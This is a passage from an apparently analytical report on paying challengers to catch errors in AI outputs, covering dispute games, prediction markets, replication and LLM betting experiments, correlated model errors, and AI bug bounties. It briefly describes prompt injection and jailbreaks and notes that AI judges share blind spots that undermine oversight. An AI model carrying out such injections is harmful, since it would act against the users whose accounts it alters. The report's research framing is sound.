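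Some organisations might check without being paid. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* notes that businesses with money in a rollup may monitor it to avoid losses. A hospital group that relied on the research assistant would have a similar motive, though only for the drugs it uses.

### Backers and the doubling game

A pharmacologist who is certain of her case may still run out of money before it is decided. A commenter in the 2018 forum thread *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* described a game where this can happen. The first player deposits one token and bets on whether the moderator would accept or reject a post. Anyone can reverse the bet by depositing twice as much as the last player. A side that doesn't respond loses its deposits to the other side. Once a deposit passes 1,000 tokens, a human judge decides the case for a fee of perhaps 100 tokens, and the winning side shares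 the rest.

Suppose the pharmacologist bets that claim 417 is wrong and the producer keeps responding:

| Challenger deposits | Her total | Producer deposits | Its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 21 | 32 | 42 |
| 64 | 85 | 128 | 170 |
| 256 | 341 | 512 | 682 |
| 1,024 | 1,365 | the judge decides | |

If the challenger has 100 tokens, she can make four deposits, totaling 85 tokens, but can't afford the fifth, which is 256. She then loses the 85 tokens however strong her evidence is, and the producer needs only 170 tokens to beat her. To reach the judge, she would need 1,365 tokens, more than 13 times the judge's fee.

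The judge could step in earlier, but her fee limits how much earlier. If she ruled right after the challenger's deposit of 64 tokens, the pot would hold 127 tokens, and only 27 after the fee. The challenger would have put in 85 in total, so she would lose money even if she won. She would first profit from winning after her deposit of 256, when she would gain 70 tokens. Other people can also make deposits on the challenger's side, so a crowd could fund the case together, but somebody still has to put up the large sums at the end.

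A backer could promise the whole 1,365 tokens. If the case goes to the judge and the challenger's side wins, the profit is 582 tokens, so a backer who expects the case to get that far needs to be at least 70% confident of winning. But a producer that knows its claim is wrong, and knows about the backer, shouldn't respond at all. The backer then wins the dispute with a single token. The pharmacologist earns nothing, because the producer has deposited nothing, and she has still spent $20 on checking. She needs a bounty as well as a backer, or a rule that the producer must deposit first.

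Staked disputes over computations have the same weakness on a much larger scale. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) studies BoLD, the dispute system that the rollup Arbitrum adopted in February 2025. An attacker can pay to keep the honest side's moves off the blockchain until the one-week challenge period runs out. The honest side needs a budget of at least $12 million to be safe against this. The figure falls to $5.6 million after accounting for the roughly 2% of blocks whose operators let default software choose the transactions.

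Attackers can also flood a dispute with false claims. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) cites estimates that the honest side needs 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose under BoLD, and 51% under the system used by Optimism, another rollup. Rollups are supposed to be safe as long as one participant is honest, but against an attacker willing to lose $10 million, that participant would need $1.34 million or $5.1 million. *Dave* therefore defines "one honest player" as a unit of resources rather than a person.

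Better rules can make a backer less necessary. Nehab and colleagues' own design groups the competing claims into matches, so that the honest side's costs grow only with the logarithm of what the attacker loses. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a party that defends a true claim against one false challenger uses the winnings to take on two more, then four, and so on. Ten rounds would defeat 1,023 challengers without any increase in the party's own bond. Both designs rely on a final step that a machine can settle exactly. But in a dispute about whether a study supports a drug dose, one wrong verdict in an early round could leave no winnings for the next.

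### Using chance to enlarge a claim

The doubling game treats a poor claimant very differently from a 1997 proposal of Hanson's that someone in the same thread thought it resembled. In *Double or Nothing Lawsuits*, Hanson imagines that your neighbour's loud party does you $50 of harm, and the neighbour knows you won't spend $500 on a lawsuit to recover it. Hanson would let you take your complaint to an official office that either doubles it or declares it worthless, with equal chances. If you could repeat this for ten rounds, you would have one chance in 1,024 of holding a claim for $51,200. A neighbour who expects this should be willing to settle for nearly $50 at the start.

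In this scheme the claimant never has to add money. Suppose the pharmacologist is owed $50 for the error in claim 417, is sure of winning, and would have to pay $500 for a hearing. After *k* doublings, her average gain is:

$50 − $500 / 2^*k*

Five doublings bring this to about $34, which covers her $20 check. The trouble is that 31 times out of 32 she gets nothing.

In *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, Abramowicz (2025) points out that Hanson's essay ignores claimants who are short of cash, and considers letting them sell their claims. A large investor could buy hundreds of small claims. If one in twenty survived, with its damages multiplied by twenty, luck would have little effect on the investor's total return. The investor would then be a backer, and the pharmacologist might get about $25 immediately.

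Abramowicz treats this as a thought experiment, because many American states restrict the sale of legal claims and legislators would find the lottery very strange. Litigation finance companies get around the restrictions in some places by lending money that the claimant repays only if she wins. Supporters say this has widened access to justice, and critics say it has encouraged weak cases. A backer of challenges to AI outputs would face the same criticism unless it lost money on weak challenges.

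Hanson would also let the accused double the claim, provided they could pay the maximum. A producer with $1 million could double a $200 claim twelve times, to $819,200, leaving the challenger one chance in 4,096 of collecting. The producer's average cost would be the same, but almost every challenger would collect nothing, and I suspect few small ones would challenge again.

Hanson's *Double Or Nothing Lawsuits, Ten Years On* adds that claimants should declare a maximum, and that the accused could deposit money that doubles or vanishes along with the claim. His later post, *Lottery Lawsuits, For Small Harm Law*, considers capping how long the odds can get, which would also limit this tactic.

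### Making the promise believable

These promises can all fail if the anchor doesn't pay. The most direct protection is money in escrow. Covering a $1,000 bounty on all 1,000 claims would take $1 million, though $30,000 would be enough about 99% of the time if errors were independent. But a single misread table that made 40 doses wrong would empty that smaller fund. The money also has to stay in escrow until the challenge period ends, which is a year in Arbel and Gilbert's example.

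Escrow shows readers only that an error would cost the producer a certain amount. A commenter on *News Accuracy Bonds* observed that a false story just before a presidential election might be worth $50 million to a candidate, far more than any normal bond. Readers may not compare the bond with what a false story is worth. *Truth warrants* reports three large studies in which social media users could accept financial responsibility for what they shared. This improved the quality of the news they shared, and people also perceived the news as more accurate. Harper and Bambauer caution that a guarantee may make a false claim seem more believable too, at least until someone challenges it. A bond could therefore do harm if nobody is trying to collect it.

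A rule published in advance makes it harder for the anchor to make excuses later. It also makes the anchor easier to exploit, since a producer bound to keep its 5-cent offers open would lose $1,000 to the fastest trader after any public correction. The producer could reserve the right to withdraw its offers when news breaks, but then it could also withdraw them when a pharmacologist starts buying.

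Reputation helps an anchor that handles many cases, but it helps much less when payments are rare. According to another comment on *News Accuracy Bonds*, a news service that works well almost never produces evidence of how well its guarantee works. A backer would have more verdicts to show, but it might protect its record by turning down difficult cases.

Having several rival anchors reduces the damage if one is corrupt or goes bankrupt. It helps less if they all screen cases with the same AI model, because they would then tend to turn down the same sound challenges.

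### When one side is much richer

The LessWrong commenter cousin_it, who doubted the odds in Christiano's wagers, reasoned that the richer expert would be more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If everyone who believes a claim can't risk that much together, he thought the scheme was basically stuck, unless Judy gambles some of her own time by handing out attention points.

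This reply suggests how much a backer needs to contribute. If a hearing costs $500 and the pharmacologist can risk $100, she needs another $400 from a backer, even if the producer has billions. In the doubling game, the amount she needs depends on the producer's wealth, because the poorer side has to keep up with the richer one.

Wealth also matters less if the same people bet many times. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who stake whatever fraction of their money makes it grow fastest in the long run. In such a market the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth:

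*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the first trader's share of all the money and *p*₁ is the probability that trader assigns to the event. If the event happens, each trader's share is multiplied by *p*ᵢ / *p*, so money moves to traders whose probability was higher than the price.

Suppose the pharmacologist has 1% of the money and is 90% sure that claim 417 is wrong, while everyone else puts the chance at 2%. The price is only 2.9 cents. But if the judge agrees with her, her share of the money rises to 31%. If she then disagrees with the others in the same way about a second claim, its price will be about 30 cents, and if she is right again, the price of a third will be 86 cents.

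Beygelzimer and colleagues score a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They also prove that, over any series of outcomes, the market's total score is worse than the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's starting share. For the pharmacologist, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6.

The proof assumes that no money enters from outside, which is unrealistic for an anchor. A producer that covers its losses from subscription income keeps its influence however often it is wrong. The correction also depends on verdicts, so it would be very slow if the judge ruled on only 1% of claims.

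### Manipulators as a source of money

A producer might also trade on its own claims just to keep their error prices low. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that this can make prices more accurate. They start from a standard model in which informed traders profit from people who trade for unrelated reasons. They add a manipulator willing to lose money to move the price toward a target.

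If the other traders know roughly what the manipulator wants, they allow for it. When they expect the producer to push a price down by 3 cents, they treat a price of 2 cents as 5, and buy. The manipulator's average target therefore has no effect on prices. But traders can't predict exactly how far the manipulator will go, and this uncertainty works like the noise in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Informed traders can profit more, so more people pay to become informed, and the price can become more accurate on average.

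In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that traders change their behavior once they know that manipulators may be around. He accepts that a manipulator's sales would lower the price if nobody else responded, and adds that the theory makes assumptions and guarantees nothing.

If the producer would sell 1,021 contracts on any claim to hold its price at 2 cents, betting against the producer would repay the $20 cost of checking the claim, much as a truth bond would. But the producer hasn't told anyone, so outsiders have to guess that it will sell. They also need the money to bet and the time to investigate. Claim 417 may have only one potential trader who could do all this. And if the producer needs a low price only until a customer signs a contract tomorrow, a correction next week will come too late.

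The next section covers laboratory results, which are mixed. *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010) found that determined manipulators with enough money can ruin a market's accuracy. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* found that merely suspecting manipulation makes managers trust prices less than they should.

### Why small challengers may stay away

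A large opponent can deter people from betting without manipulating anything because, as in the no-trade theorem, its willingness to bet suggests that it knows something they don't. One commenter on Christiano's post said he wouldn't offer 80-to-1 odds even on something he was 99% sure of. Those odds break even at 98.8% confidence, so a very small added doubt would make the bet unfavorable.

An anchor can avoid sending this signal by making the same offer on every claim. The pharmacologist then learns nothing about claim 417 from the producer's offer to bet on it. If the producer chose which claims to back, its offers would discourage checkers from examining those claims and steer them toward the rest.

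People may also avoid bets for social reasons. A blogger at Econlib (2010) wrote that stakes of $100 deterred more than 95% of the people who disagreed with him. He thought this was partly because they were also risking their reputations, and partly because many of their spouses disapproved. This is one person's experience, but a pharmacologist might well hesitate to accuse a large company of an error under her own name. A backer could file the challenge under its own name instead, and bear the embarrassment if the challenge failed.

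Other challengers may leave the work to the large participant. If a hospital group would save $30,000 by getting a dose corrected, it will pay for the dispute, and smaller hospitals will benefit for free. This works for a single dose, but over time the smaller hospitals have no reason to keep anyone who can check doses, and nobody is ready to take over if the large group stops.

### Anchors with an interest in the verdict

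A producer that sells truth bonds loses about $1,000 each time the judge finds an error, so it would prefer a lenient judge. In *News Accuracy Bonds*, each bond lists the acceptable judging organisations, which would let the producer choose lenient ones. Hanson proposes certifying a limited set of judges, but someone independent of the producers would have to certify them.

The conflict is worse if the judge is also the anchor. As the standing counterparty, the judge would have a financial stake in every verdict, so Buterin's worry about a moderator who bets would always apply. Even an honest judge becomes more exposed to outside influence as an anchor adds money. Harper and Bambauer (2026) warn in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* that once arbiters matter, they become targets for pressure and persuasion.

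A producer could also pose as a backer. Abramowicz cites the legal scholar Stephen Marks's warning that people who cause injuries shouldn't be able to buy the future claims against them, because they would then have less reason to be careful. The producer of an AI output could buy the pharmacologist's challenge for $25 and drop it, and readers would go on seeing the wrong dose. Requiring every backer to publish the evidence it buys would prevent this.

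Some backers could profit from challenges indirectly. Hindenburg Research, which closed in early 2025, investigated companies for fraud, bet that their share prices would fall, and then published its findings. Harper and Bambauer see it as a working example of paying people to uncover the truth. Claim 417 wouldn't move a company's share price, but a pattern of dangerous errors might, and an investor who had bet on a fall would gladly pay to prove that the pattern exists. That investor would also profit from exaggerating the errors. A rival AI company would have a similar motive to fund challenges, except where its own model makes the same mistake.

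## What controlled experiments show

Researchers have tested parts of these schemes in experiments, first with people and more recently with AI models. The organisers nearly always recruited or assigned the participants and supplied the money, so the results are better evidence of how well challengers perform than of whether any would choose to take part.

### Markets with paid manipulators

*Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports a laboratory test of price manipulation. Traders had private information about an asset's value, and some also had a financial incentive to distort its price. The manipulators did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they would trade. In a later experiment by Deck and colleagues, well-funded manipulators did make prices less accurate.

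The two results are compatible if manipulation fails only when informed traders can afford to trade against it. Both experiments supplied these traders, but a real market has to attract them.

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* found that managers' distrust of prices led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. So a producer that trades on its own outputs could lead readers to ignore an accurate price.

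### Betting on whether studies will replicate

In the closest human test of betting on a verdict, some researchers repeated published experiments while others bet on whether the results would be the same. The published finding corresponds to claim 417, and the repeat experiment corresponds to the judge.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets in two rounds on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate. They recruited researchers through mailing lists, and 47 people traded in the first round and 45 in the second. Each participant received $100 to trade with, and the markets used Hanson's market maker. Before trading, participants also estimated in a survey how likely each study was to replicate.

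If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 studies that had results. The survey average was right about 23 of 40. Giving more weight to self-rated experts lowered that to 20, no better than chance.

The advantage over surveys has been smaller in other projects. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues) covered 21 studies, and the organisers again provided the traders' money. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two others. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known findings that students at the University of Hong Kong had tried to replicate. Traders received $50 each, and 64 people traded in one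 round and 50 in the other.

| | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues | 41 | 39% | 71% | 58% |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Gordon and colleagues, four projects combined | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% |

Traders were too optimistic in every project. In the combined data, prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Traders might overrate an AI producer's claims in the same way.

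A much cheaper method, based on p-values alone, predicted replication about as well as the markets. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and every published paper in these projects reported one below 0.05 or close to it. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, 74% of the findings in the combined data with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, against 28% of the rest. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Market prices did correlate more strongly with the outcomes than this rule did (0.58 against 0.46), but a sponsor should probably test how well a simple automatic check works before paying for a market.

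Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues studied a market in which the judge could check only some of the claims, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the organisers would repeat only 26 of the experiments: the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between. A bet on one of those 17 had a 2-in-17 chance of counting, so it paid 8.5 times as much if it did. This scaling is a milder version of making *b* a hundred times larger when the judge rules on 1% of claims.

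Ten of the 12 findings with the highest market prices replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. A judge who checked only the lowest 12 would have found 8 failures, compared with 5 or 6 in a random 12 if the untested studies failed as often as the tested ones. The groups are small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Since roughly half of the findings failed to replicate, these results don't show how well traders would find rare errors, such as 20 among 1,000 claims.

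Even repeating an experiment doesn't always settle a dispute about its findings. Camerer and colleagues sent their replication plans to the original researchers for comment in advance. After seeing the results, one team of original researchers argued that the project had tested the wrong finding, and another said they had never approved the plan.

### Language models betting on each other's answers

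AI challengers could check far more claims than people can, if they can tell when an answer is likely to be wrong. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three language models predicted whether six others had answered 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs, the three predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of play money on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million units and were told to finish with as much as possible.

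Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The size of the bets was more informative:

| Size of bet | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Betting does make a model's confidence visible, as Todasco concludes, but in the comparison runs the model was asked only for a yes or a no. Asking for a probability might have shown that confidence just as well.

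The task was also easier than it sounds, because four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly and the other two answered fewer than 40%. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the bettors were on average. The bettors didn't know these rates at the start, but they saw results after each of the four rounds and reached 87% accuracy in the last one. They may mostly have learned which models were good, while a challenger has to tell which of a good model's answers are wrong, which is harder.

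The models had to take part and bet at least one unit on every prediction. In one run, Qwen 3 Max Thinking came as close as it could to staying out by betting one unit on every prediction in the first round, and it raised its bets only after seeing some results. Nobody had to take the other side of the bets, and a real trader would be very unlikely to offer even odds against a model that gets 95% of its answers right.

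### A market maker that argues with its copy

In another type of experiment, the "price" is one model's stated probability, and a second model tries to change it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in 2020 as "AI safety via market making". Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simple version on 16 models:

1. One model, the market maker, judges a question with two possible answers and gives its reasons and a probability.
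2. A copy of the same model, the trader, writes an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible.
3. The market maker reads the argument and gives a new probability.
4. They continue until three probabilities in a row are within 0.2 of each other, or until the market maker has given ten.

Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's final answers with its first ones on five sets of factual, ethical and common-sense questions. The average change in accuracy for a model family ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 10. Qwen models improved the most. GPT-4.1 gained at most 2.5 points and became slightly less accurate on two of the five sets. Some of the improvement may come from reconsidering alone, since the main comparison had no condition in which the market maker reconsidered its answers without a trader.

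Despite the name, no money changed hands, and the trader couldn't decline to argue. The trader and the market maker were the same model, so they probably shared many misconceptions. Gho and colleagues didn't test deliberately deceptive traders, even though the trader's instructions favour any large change in the probability, including one in the wrong direction.

### Buying information about information

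A challenger's evidence can mislead a judge even if all of it is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the chance to 40%, but a second lowers it to 20%. A seller who earns more by changing the buyer's mind would reveal only the first.

The proposed remedy is recursive inspection. The buyer sends an AI agent to read the information on offer and decide what to buy. That agent can return to the market for information about what it is reading, using another agent to choose it, and so on down to a fixed depth. The final decision draws on everything the agents bought.

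Keeping the information bought at every level can lead to a better decision. Suppose the buyer learns that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the next level, an agent buys the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used this fact only to assess the first two and then discarded it, the buyer would eat rice, even though boiled legumes would have been better.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other protocol in a broad class does better on average, when performance is judged before the buyer sees any offers. They also built a working server, with automated sellers that can answer an agent's questions. But they report no trial with participants, so it isn't known whether sellers would join or how well the agents would choose. They consider the method unsuitable when information is expensive to produce, which would rule out most $20 checks.

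They propose a related scheme for training AI models, in which copies of one model take turns adding information and a person rewards each copy according to how much its contribution improved the decision. They also point out a flaw in it. Suppose a true statement has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make, and answering the rebuttal takes 100 units of effort. The model won't make the statement, because defending it takes too much effort. The pharmacologist could be in the same position if the producer can raise a plausible doubt about her source in five minutes and she needs a week to answer it.

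### Finding an error and naming it

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight language models find errors in long solutions to difficult problems. The problems came from medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Each model had to classify the reasoning as flawed or sound and describe any mistake. Another AI model compared that description with an expert's.

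| Material | Best model names the right error | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% (three clinicians voting) |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Faulty arguments that reach the right verdict on a program | 40% | 26% (programmers) |

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants AI challengers, and current models probably do better, since those tested date from 2024 and 2025. But noticing an error and explaining it were separate skills. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the error. A bounty that pays for any correct "wrong" verdict would reward both models equally, although a bad explanation is much less useful to the judge.

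Reference material helped models find errors. On the same science questions, the best model identified the first error 69% of the time without seeing a correct solution, while OpenAI's o3 did so 79% of the time when it could see one. A producer that publishes its sources may therefore get better challenges.

In most of the datasets, about half or more of the solutions or sentences were flawed, which makes false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. Suppose a model catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If half of the answers are wrong, nine out of ten flags are right. On the research assistant's 1,000 claims, the same model would flag 18 errors and 98 correct claims. Staking $100 on each flag to win $50 would lose $8,900 overall.

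### Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes

Todasco's figures allow a rough test of how much different models' mistakes overlap. If the six models' mistakes had been unrelated, all six would have been right on about 7 of the 100 questions, by this report's calculation from their accuracy rates. All six were right on 11. This suggests that their mistakes overlapped slightly more than they would by chance, perhaps because some questions were harder for every model.

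Larger studies have found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

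Suppose the research assistant's producer compares its answers with a second model's and sends every disagreement to a judge. If the second model also gets 10 of the 20 false claims wrong and makes the same error in 60% of those cases, 6 errors never reach the judge. The real number might be lower, because a drug dose can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Still, ten challengers with ten different owners could all miss the same 6 errors.

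The judge can have the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. A challenger built on an unusual model might therefore find the most valuable errors but have the most trouble persuading an AI judge of them.

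### Who came, and whose money they risked

Only the replication markets come close to testing whether challengers would take part. Chandrashekar and colleagues advertised on mailing lists and social media and received 224 sign-ups over two rounds. Only 114 of these led to any trading, although each trader got $50 for free. Dreber and colleagues offered $100, and 92 of the 101 people who signed up traded. This higher rate can't be attributed to the larger payment, because the projects differed in too many other ways and neither tried different amounts on similar groups of people. Both projects also covered topics that interested the researchers they invited, and a list of drug doses may not interest potential challengers as much.

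The traders could lose only money that the project had given them. Chandrashekar and colleagues also paid nothing for unused points, so traders had a reason to bet even without a strong opinion. A challenger who has to post $100 of her own money has a reason to stay out unless she is confident. These experiments can't show how many good challenges such a stake would prevent.

The organisers anchored every replication market by acting as both sponsor and standing counterparty. In Dreber and colleagues' markets, *b* was worth $100, so the market maker could lose at most $69 on a study if its market opened at 50%. Adding the money in the traders' accounts gives a maximum of about $12,000 for the 44 studies, or $280 each. No comparison market ran without this money, so nobody can tell how much of the trading depended on it. A survey alone would have cost less, but people may have answered the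 surveys more carefully because they were about to bet on the same questions.

The AI experiments provide even less evidence about entry, because the researchers ran every model themselves. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to decide whether to pay for an AI challenger's computing time before it finds anything, and none of these experiments included that decision.

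## Bounty programmes in operation

Software companies have long run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws in the companies' products. In 2023, Google's programmes paid 632 people in 68 countries. The records of such programmes give some idea of who responds to a larger reward. In 2026, several programmes received too many reports because AI had made them take almost no effort to write.

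### What larger rewards brought Google

In July 2024, Google raised its main bounty programme's rewards, which had hardly changed since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare bug reports before and after the change. All the researchers who wrote it are affiliated with Google. Their data cover 957 bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and bugs from special grants or events.

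Google received about 35 bugs a month before it changed its rewards in July 2024 and 48 after, a rise of 37%. It isn't clear that the rewards caused this. A test for a sudden jump at that point estimated 10 extra bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. The rise also disappears without the bugs in Google's cloud products. Google launched a separate cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity may explain part of the increase. However, a large grant that December drew leading researchers away from the rest of the main programme, which could have hidden a real rise there.

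The elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the average payment goes with about 20% more bugs.

| | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
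| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Bugs in the most sensitive products (Tier 0) | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The first three Tier 0 figures are calculated from other numbers in the study. They imply about 6 such bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after, which is why the interval is so wide. Even so, Tier 0 bugs provide the best evidence that the money made a difference. Their rewards rose the most, and the estimated increase in the test for a sudden jump was about 2.3 bugs a month (p = 0.03). Wang and colleagues conclude that valuable bugs respond more strongly to pay than bugs in general. This holds for two of their three measures of value, but on the third, bugs that reviewers rated as severe responded hardly more than the rest.

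The extra bugs were expensive. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment gives about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 after it, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Much of that money went on bugs that people would probably have reported anyway, though the later bugs were also better on average. In the simple model of shared bounties described earlier, less than doubling the bounty raised the share of errors found from 18% to 80%, a far larger increase than Google saw in its total number of bugs.

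After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, about the same number of researchers sent in their first report each month as before. But the newcomers included a small group, none of them from Google's other programmes, who found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Established researchers also found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more exceptional reports. The share of bugs in ordinary Google products fell by half, so some of these researchers had probably moved their effort to better-paid targets.

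Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled, worked harder because of the money, or left another company's programme. If they switched programmes, some of the work Google gained was work the other company lost.

The study suggests that two kinds of people report bugs. Most are "incidental" researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product. Once the reward is large enough to make writing up the flaw worthwhile, raising it further has little effect on them. Professionals go looking for flaws and choose targets by the size of the reward. A pharmacologist who notices a wrong dose at work is an incidental researcher. A modest reward might persuade her to report claim 417, but a much larger one might not persuade her to check 50 other drugs.

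### Security flaws and wrong answers

AI developers run bounty programmes too, but they pay mainly for security flaws. Google (2023) published criteria for its AI products that separate attacks on other people from bad answers. The programme covers some prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI system will read, for example to change a victim's account without the victim noticing. Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products* lists what the programme excludes, including jailbreaks, in which users get the system to break its own safety rules, as well as "hallucinations" and factually inaccurate responses in a user's own session. Google has a separate channel for reporting those.

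Claim 417 is a factually inaccurate response. Under these criteria the pharmacologist could report it, but she wouldn't earn anything.

Google set up a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025, having already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. According to SecurityWeek, Google doesn't consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues", and the new one excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections as excluded, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were covered. Both sources say the programme doesn't cover harmful or wrong content.

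Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, some run by developers and others by security agencies or public databases. The Anthropic and Google programmes they examined, and the one OpenAI runs through the bounty company Bugcrowd, take reports of vulnerabilities. All three have a route to public disclosure and some coordination with other organisations. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content has neither.

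Developers sometimes pay people to get past their safety defences. Wang and colleagues mention one such bounty, which Anthropic announced in 2025. Bounties for ordinary mistakes are harder to budget for. A security flaw is usually a single fault that engineers can fix once, and a working attack proves that it exists. A language model may give thousands of wrong answers, and correcting one needn't correct the next. A developer that promised $1,000 for each could not predict how much it would pay. This uncertainty may be why developers avoid the promise, though it is also a reason for their customers to want it.

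People who find a serious flaw often don't know where to report it. Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, on forms that range from 7 fields to 53. In response, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a tool called FLARE-AI. It asks a few questions to classify the flaw, shows only the fields that apply, and can send one standard report to several developers and databases. This would save a lot of work for careless reporters as well as honest ones, and by 2026 careless reports were a more pressing problem for most programmes than the difficulty of reporting.

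### Too many reports

The surge in AI-generated reports reached smaller programmes first. The software tool curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 because of what its creator, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports". Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, most of them false alarms or low-quality AI findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April.

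Google had a similar problem with its bounty for open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse). In March 2026 it described a "massive surge" of AI-generated reports, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger the bug. Others identified real mistakes in code that never runs. Google asked for stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor bugs, but it continued to receive such reports.

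On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still takes reports about its supply chain, such as ways to tamper with code before it reaches users, and has promised an update in early 2027. The paused programme was one of two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison because their rewards hadn't changed. Together, the two programmes received reports of only about 15 genuine bugs a month in 2023 and 2024.

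Reviewing bug reports can cost more than paying the bounties. If one report in 20 were valid and an engineer spent $100 worth of time on each report, finding one real bug would cost $2,000. Before the pause, Google paid between $101 and $7,500 for a flaw in an open-source product, so reviewing could easily have cost more than the reward for many of these bugs.

AI also finds many real bugs. Keverenge reports that one of Google's AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. Such discoveries leave fewer bugs for outsiders to find and make more of their reports duplicates. GrapheneOS, which makes a secure version of Android, has warned that Google is overwhelmed by genuine discoveries too, and that this is affecting how it delivers Android fixes.

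SecurityWeek reports that some rewards for flaws in Google's Chrome browser are now a tenth of what they were, although the largest remains $250,000. Google still expects its total bounty payments to rise in 2026, after a record $17.1 million in 2025. A surge in AI-written reports can overwhelm a programme even while AI makes genuine bugs easier to find.

### Proof, reputation and invitation

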